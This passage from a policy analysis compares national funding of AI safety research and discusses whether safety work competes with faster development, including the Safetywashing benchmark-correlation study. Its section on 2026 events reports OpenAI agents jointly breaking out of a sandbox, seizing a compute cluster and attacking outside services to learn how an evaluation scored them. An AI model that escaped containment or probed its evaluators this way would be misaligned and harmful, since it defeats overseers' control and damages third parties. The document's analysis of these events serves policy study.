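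The EU AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A company that sells such software must show that it is robust enough, but the Act sets no threshold, so the company has a reason to pay for a test that regulators will accept. An American researcher who invents a better test may have to rely on companies to buy it voluntarily.

That demand is limited because companies benefit from tests that are cheap and easy to pass, and they will pay mainly for tests of products they already sell. Research on why large models fail in unfamiliar situations would still depend on grants.

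The Commission both funds research and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It should know which tests its inspectors lack, and it can ask for them in the next work programme. But researchers who depend on its grants may hesitate to publish findings that make its rules look weak.

### China's grants and its diplomatic statements

China's National Natural Science Foundation, which awards state research grants, has a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. Its project guidelines list poor robustness and interpretability among the weaknesses of deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models. The plan also promotes the use of AI in other sciences, so it combines safety topics with capability goals, as the American lists do.

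The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, calls for AI that always remains under human control, but it is a diplomatic statement and awards no grants. Neither it nor the White House's call for "trusted autonomy" in missile defence is evidence that the government concerned funds control research. The foundation does not regulate AI companies; the Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the main rules on generative AI.

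### Comparison with the United States

| Funder | Who names the priority | Separate safety budget | Does the funder regulate AI? | How it judges results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Alignment Project | AI Security Institute | Yes, £27 million in the first round | No | Milestone reports and a final evaluation |
| UK: ARIA's Safeguarded AI | The programme director, with ARIA's leaders | Yes, £59 million, now partly for cybersecurity | No | For cybersecurity, machine-checked proofs and an independent attack team |
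| Canada: CIFAR programme | The government sets the field; researchers propose projects | Yes, $27 million | No | Knowledge for policymakers, trained specialists and knowledge transfer |
| EU: Horizon Europe | European Commission | No, safety is part of wider AI calls | Yes, for general-purpose models | Reports; completed work packages for lump-sum grants |
| China: National Natural Science Foundation | The foundation, in its project guidelines | No, safety topics are part of a wider AI plan | No | Final reports to the foundation |
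| United States | Congress and the White House, then each agency | Only for some programmes | No, for NSF, DARPA and the testing centre | Researchers' reports at NSF; demonstrations in AI Forge |

The British and Canadian funds show that a government can give safety research its own budget before everyone agrees what safety means. The AI Security Institute wrote a definition for one fund and applied it, as NSF did in 2023. American officials could do so again without waiting for a definition that suits every agency.

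A separate budget does not make the research secure. In Britain, the Alignment Project's second funding round did not open on schedule, and ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition after a few conversations. Neither the delay nor the cancellation followed a change of government or a budget cut. In the US, NSF let its programme lapse after two years.

Being able to change course easily also has benefits. The Alignment Project made its first awards less than seven months after its launch, while an American agency on the usual budget calendar starts to plan about 18 months before the money becomes available. ARIA's leaders could also act on new evidence about AI progress within weeks, while a programme manager who depended on a research budget memorandum might wait a year for the next one. DARPA's quick start on AI Forge shows that the American system also has a faster route.

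Governments' reasons for funding safety research may also influence which projects they choose. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" when he announced the alignment grants. CIFAR likewise argued that doubts about safety were keeping Canadian businesses from using AI. The White House has been more concerned with AI that the armed forces can rely on. This difference may explain why Canada paid for work on dialects and courts while DARPA asked how to protect groups of agents from an enemy. The British fund is an exception, because its two main questions are about dangerous actions by AI systems rather than customers' confidence.

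#### Differences in size and law

The sums are hard to compare. The Alignment Project awarded more in one round than NSF planned to spend on its safety programme over two years. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so a proportionate American fund would need more than £200 million. The United States also has more places where safety research could be taking place without being publicly reported, including defence programmes and national laboratories. The British total is uncertain too, because ARIA both funds Safeguarded AI and is a partner in the Alignment Project, so adding up the programmes' announced sums could count some money twice.

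Budget announcements are also more certain in Britain than in the United States. A British government normally has a majority in Parliament, so the AI Security Institute is very likely to receive its £120 million. The $28 million that the President requested for the American testing centre is only a proposal until Congress acts. American reformers would find Britain's budget process much harder to copy than its application form.

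The British institute also depends on decisions in Washington. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and most of the leading developers are American. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to one of the company's models. Narayan later confirmed that testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way. He said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last.

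More money would not remove that dependence, and Britain does not yet have the legal power to remove it. When Narayan promised stronger protections against AI threats in autumn 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported an objection from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The American government has much closer access to the companies, with or without a law, so the American centre's $11 million could pay for research on unreleased models that a larger British budget cannot.

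It is too early to say which government has paid for the better research. The Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026, and ARIA's cybersecurity teams are due to work until November 2027.

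## Whether faster AI development and safety research compete

Faster AI development and safety research compete for specialists, computing power and money. But some safety research also makes AI more capable or more widely used, so the two do not always conflict. How much they compete depends on the kind of research and who pays for it.

### Safety as a help to adoption

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, argues that safety research helps AI spread by winning trust, and the White House makes a similar case for interpretability in defence. A hospital that can check how often an X-ray program fails will probably buy it sooner, and in that case there is no trade-off between safety and adoption.

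The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, warned in an August 2026 report that serious harm from AI could lead to hasty laws, such as a general ban on AI data centres, that would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Preventing the harm would therefore protect the pace of development.

People can trust a system that isn't safe. A company can win customers with a confident, friendly product, and customers cannot see whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. The argument that safety research promotes adoption is strongest for failures that buyers notice, such as wrong diagnoses. Most customers hope never to need a way to shut down a runaway agent, so the argument gives much less support to research on that problem.

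### The race with China

Kratsios has argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead. In January 2026 he told a House subcommittee that differing state laws favour the largest technology companies, which can afford to comply with all of them. He also said the administration was resisting "global AI governance" at the United Nations and the G7 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that he asked for "regulatory clarity and certainty" but gave few details of the national rules he wanted.

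He returned to Congress on 22 July and told the full House science committee that the country "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower". Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

The strongest argument against delaying AI development for safety checks is that the delay could make the world less safe. If American developers spend six months on checks that Chinese developers skip, a Chinese company could take the lead. China would then have more say over which safeguards the most capable systems have.

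This is an argument against rules that make developers wait. Research grants do not make them wait, and Kratsios did not tell the committee that safety research was slowing the country down. Safety research can still take engineers away from building larger models when they study shutdown methods, and tests can use computing time that would otherwise go to training. But this slows development much less than a general delay would.

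Democrats replied that the administration was weakening American research. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, proposed renaming the July hearing "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science in the People's Republic of China". In January, Haley Stevens of Michigan had complained about a proposed 2026 budget that would have cut $325 million and 500 laboratory jobs from NIST, though Congress did not cut nearly that much.

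The Institute for Progress treats an American lead in AI as time the country can use for safety. Seven of its 23 proposals aim to lengthen the lead, such as by tightening export controls on chips and better protecting models against theft. A country with a nine-month lead can devote three months to safety and still be ahead. But the lead improves safety only if companies use the time that way, and competition between American companies gives each of them a reason not to.

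### Who should pay

Schmidt Sciences argues that companies neglect safety research that is hard to make money from, and Kratsios and Vought accept the general principle.

Suppose a better way to contain AI agents costs *c* to develop and prevents damage worth *B*. The developer would bear only a share *s* of that damage, and other people would bear the rest. The developer gains from doing the research only if

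*sB* > *c*,

while society gains whenever *B* > *c*. If the research costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of damage, of which the developer would bear 20%, the developer saves $8 million and loses $2 million overall. It will not do the work, although society would be $30 million better off.

The main objection to public funding is that companies already pay for some of this research. If a company would have spent $6 million on a project anyway, a $10 million federal grant adds only $4 million of new work. Agencies often cannot tell how much a company would have spent, because much of the best information about AI research "remains inside company walls", as Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

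The same example also supports making companies pay, since they create the risk. A developer legally liable for all $40 million of damage would have good reason to spend the $10 million itself. The European Union's AI Act makes companies pay for testing. Kratsios and Vought also want more money from industry, but because they see private contributions as a sign of market demand and a way to spread risk. They do not say that companies owe the money.

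Liability works badly when the damage is more than the company can pay, or when nobody can trace it to one developer. A company that funds research directly can also choose the questions and keep embarrassing results private.

A levy would let the government collect the money while someone independent chose the research. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise $725 million, about 66 times the budget of the federal testing centre. The levy would also fall on data centres that have little to do with dangerous AI, and companies might pass the cost on to their customers.

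### Protective technology ahead of dangerous capability

A government can also try to get defences ready sooner without changing the speed of AI development. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, introduces a collection of such projects, which it describes as ideas to accelerate AI for science and security.

The case for funding defences without slowing AI development depends on timing. According to the Institute for Progress, AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they do much better than virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Suppose a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus is one year away and a good defence against the virus is three years away, leaving the public exposed for two years. Funding that brought the defence forward by 18 months would cut the exposure to six months, even if no developer slowed down.

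Of the six positions, this one conflicts least with faster AI development, but it is hard for officials to carry out. They have to predict which dangers will come first, then get hospitals, utilities and software companies to adopt defences against them. Some protective tools, such as the flaw-finding systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, could also help attackers. Stronger defences would limit the damage from an AI system that its developer cannot control, but would not give the developer control over it.

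### Safety scores that measure capability

Safety research can also make AI more capable. A model that follows instructions better is easier to control and sell. This overlap makes it harder for funders to measure progress on safety, because a safety score may rise when the model has only become more capable in general.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They use the title word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

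1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the scores on one scale and found the weighted combination that best separated the models. It explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

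The last step uses Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it equals

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *m* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and exactly opposite ones give −100%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they noted that the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%.

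| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (two tests) | 62.1% and 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising advanced AI (two tests) | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Resistance to older, fixed text attacks (three tests) | 45.8% to 81.5% |
| Social bias (three tests) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
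| Resistance to jailbreaks (three tests) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three tests) | −87.5% to −81.1% |

A positive figure means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores. Scores on about half of the tests were closely tied to capability. In the last four rows, more capable models did no better or did worse, so waiting for better models is unlikely to solve those problems. The weapons result is partly true by definition, because knowing more biology and chemistry is part of being more capable.

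Whether a calibration score tracks accuracy can depend on the formula. Ren and colleagues compared two formulas. The first measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%. The second, the Brier score, also rewards accurate answers, and its correlation was 95.5%. A research team could therefore report better calibration on the Brier score just by training a larger model.

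The study shows that capability can raise some safety scores, but this does not prove that safety research raises capability. Even when the correlation is high, scores may rise only slightly with capability, as someone apparently on the study's team pointed out in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. If larger models improve a score from 50 to 53 and a new safety method improves it to 80, the method's effect is easy to distinguish from the effect of model size.

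#### Later tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture in newer models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with each other, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

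A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. In one popular bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and scores on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

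Tests of refusal were an exception. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This kind of safety conflicts directly with usefulness, and a funder who rewarded refusals alone might get a model that refuses too much.

For agents, the answer depends heavily on the measure and on how many models researchers compare. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. One score correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, while another, the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared, correlated at 0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models (a correlation of −0.64) vanished when the researchers compared 18 (0.02). On the test's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe"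 would have beaten five of 21 models.

Other recent work found little connection between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to behave safely. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that safety-specific training reduced weaknesses by more than general improvement would predict.

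Greater capability does not reliably make AI models safer, and targeted research can help. Agencies can also guard against funding capability work that is labelled as safety research. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one source of this mislabelling, because researchers have a reason to describe their projects as safety research when funders want to pay for it. NSF excluded such projects, but an agency could go further and require each team to test the same model for both safety and capability before and after its work.

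Capability gains may speed up safety research too. The Institute for Progress reports that in an Anthropic experiment on an open AI safety problem, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%, each with about five to seven days. The result comes from a company testing its own models on a single problem. If it holds more widely, faster AI development could speed up safety research, provided developers use their models for it.

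### Testing the crowding-out argument

In their memorandum for 2028, Kratsios and Vought prefer AI for science to areas of AI research where private capital is already abundant. The difference in scale seems to support them. The $5 billion that agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission is about 0.7% of the $725 billion that the four companies planned to spend. But the two sums measure different things:

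- The companies' money buys buildings, chips and other equipment, much of it to serve customers. Genesis money is for research awards, data and scientific facilities.
- The companies' figure is new spending in a single year, while the Genesis total has no stated period and may include things that agencies already own.
- Capital spending leaves out most researchers' salaries, and the $725 billion leaves out every other AI company.

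The ratio is therefore only a rough guide, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that public money will change little if it goes where the companies are already spending. Another $11 million would add about 0.0015% to the four companies' planned spending but would double the federal testing centre's budget. If each doubling of a budget brought roughly the same benefit, the money would do far more at the centre. That assumption tends to overstate the benefit to small programmes, which may not find enough qualified people to spend the money well.

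The argument is weaker as a reason to choose Genesis over safety research. Companies also invest in AI for science; Google DeepMind, for example, built AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Kratsios and Vought's principle requires a subject-by-subject comparison, but the $725 billion figure doesn't show how much companies spend on safety. If the share were 0.1%, it would come to $725 million, far more than the known federal programmes. If it were 0.001%, it would be about $7 million, less than the centre's budget.

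Skilled people can also run short, as well as money. At the July hearing, Kratsios said that experts in testing AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Private companies are outbidding the government for these experts. More federal grants could make this worse for a time by raising salaries without adding researchers, so some of the money would have to go toward training new ones.

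### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how an evaluation was scoring them.

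More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that month asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to build the tools to control how fast AI systems improve other AI systems. They argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that full automation would bring serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

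The Institute for Progress found empirical support for the claim about automation but thought the other two rested more on qualitative argument. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR model projects 99% automation in 2032. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress independently, had seen no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August.

The companies then chose to slow some of their own work, though no law required it. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Anthropic announced the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again after further incidents with its agents, according to the Associated Press.

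The government's response also relied largely on voluntary measures. In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary accord on internal safety teams and outside auditors. Two weeks later, Senators Cantwell and Rounds sent their letter supporting the testing centre.

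#### Evidence about risk

The break-in is strong evidence that AI agents can work together to defeat a leading company's containment. It happened on real networks and affected an outside company, which makes it stronger evidence than a laboratory test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. But the agents were being tested on hacking skills, and the case does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

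The letter is weaker evidence because its signatories, who know their companies' research well, chose to sign and may not represent their colleagues. The pauses suggest that executives took the danger seriously enough to accept delays, although public and political pressure may have influenced them too.

#### Evidence about research funding

None of these events shows that more public research would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI may have lacked a method that nobody has invented yet, which would be a reason for a research grant. Or it may have failed to apply existing security practices, which would be a reason for inspections, liability or better engineering at the company's expense, but not for a grant.

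The government had also already listed the problem. DARPA included secure sandboxes and groups of agents among the AI Forge challenges on 1 June, the month before the attack. No project could have produced results in that time. The case therefore shows how late the research started more than whether it would have worked.

A pause in AI development frees computers and engineers but does not fund research, and safety improves only if the company assigns them to safety problems. The September accord adds teams and auditors inside companies, but they may find faults in particular models without publishing anything other researchers can use.

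The debate about the testing centre's budget began before the attack. In June, the House science committee unanimously passed H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law, with $20 million a year. Obernolte had proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he could not say exactly what the centre would need. After OpenAI's disclosure, he again named $100 million and called the centre's mission more urgent.

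### The Institute for Progress's proposals

The Institute for Progress looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. It wanted each one to target only serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI or penalising the more cautious companies and countries. It also ruled out regulators that would be easy to misuse.

*Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, proposes a conditional form of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, protective technology or new uses of existing AI. AI could still improve faster under this plan than it does today. The thresholds are the hard part because AI self-improvement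 happens mostly inside private companies.

Several of the 23 proposals would pay for research or testing directly:

- Congress would give the testing centre at least $84 million a year, three times the President's request for 2027.
- DARPA and NSF would set up research programmes on verification, meaning ways for companies or countries to check that others are keeping an agreement about AI.
- The centre and industry would lead a consortium to build verification tools, with prize competitions that philanthropists pay for.
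- Agencies would invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

Verification could reduce the conflict between safety and the race with China, because the United States might accept limits on the riskiest research if it could confirm that China was following them too. Fist and colleagues also support laws that would make companies disclose risks. One bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

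Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described the proposals as giving governments more options as powerful systems arrive. Anthropic would benefit from some of them, such as federal help against foreign rivals that copy American models. Fist and colleagues themselves were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government might carry it out badly.

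### Kratsios on money

At the July hearing, Kratsios agreed that the testing centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to recruit skilled people for limited terms in government. FedScoop did not report him endorsing a specific amount of funding.

GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* reported that he wanted to modernise how the government funds research as a whole rather than simply spend more. Babin likewise said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin* that a golden age "is not measured by how much government spends".

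Overall research funding is due to fall in 2027, so money for safety research would have to come from another subject. Kratsios called the Genesis Mission the "crown jewel" of American AI for science. MeriTalk reported that he also plans to move research funding from universities towards individual researchers and private companies. Under that plan, the university teams that NSF's safety programme and AI Forge rely on could lose support even if federal spending on AI safety stayed the same.
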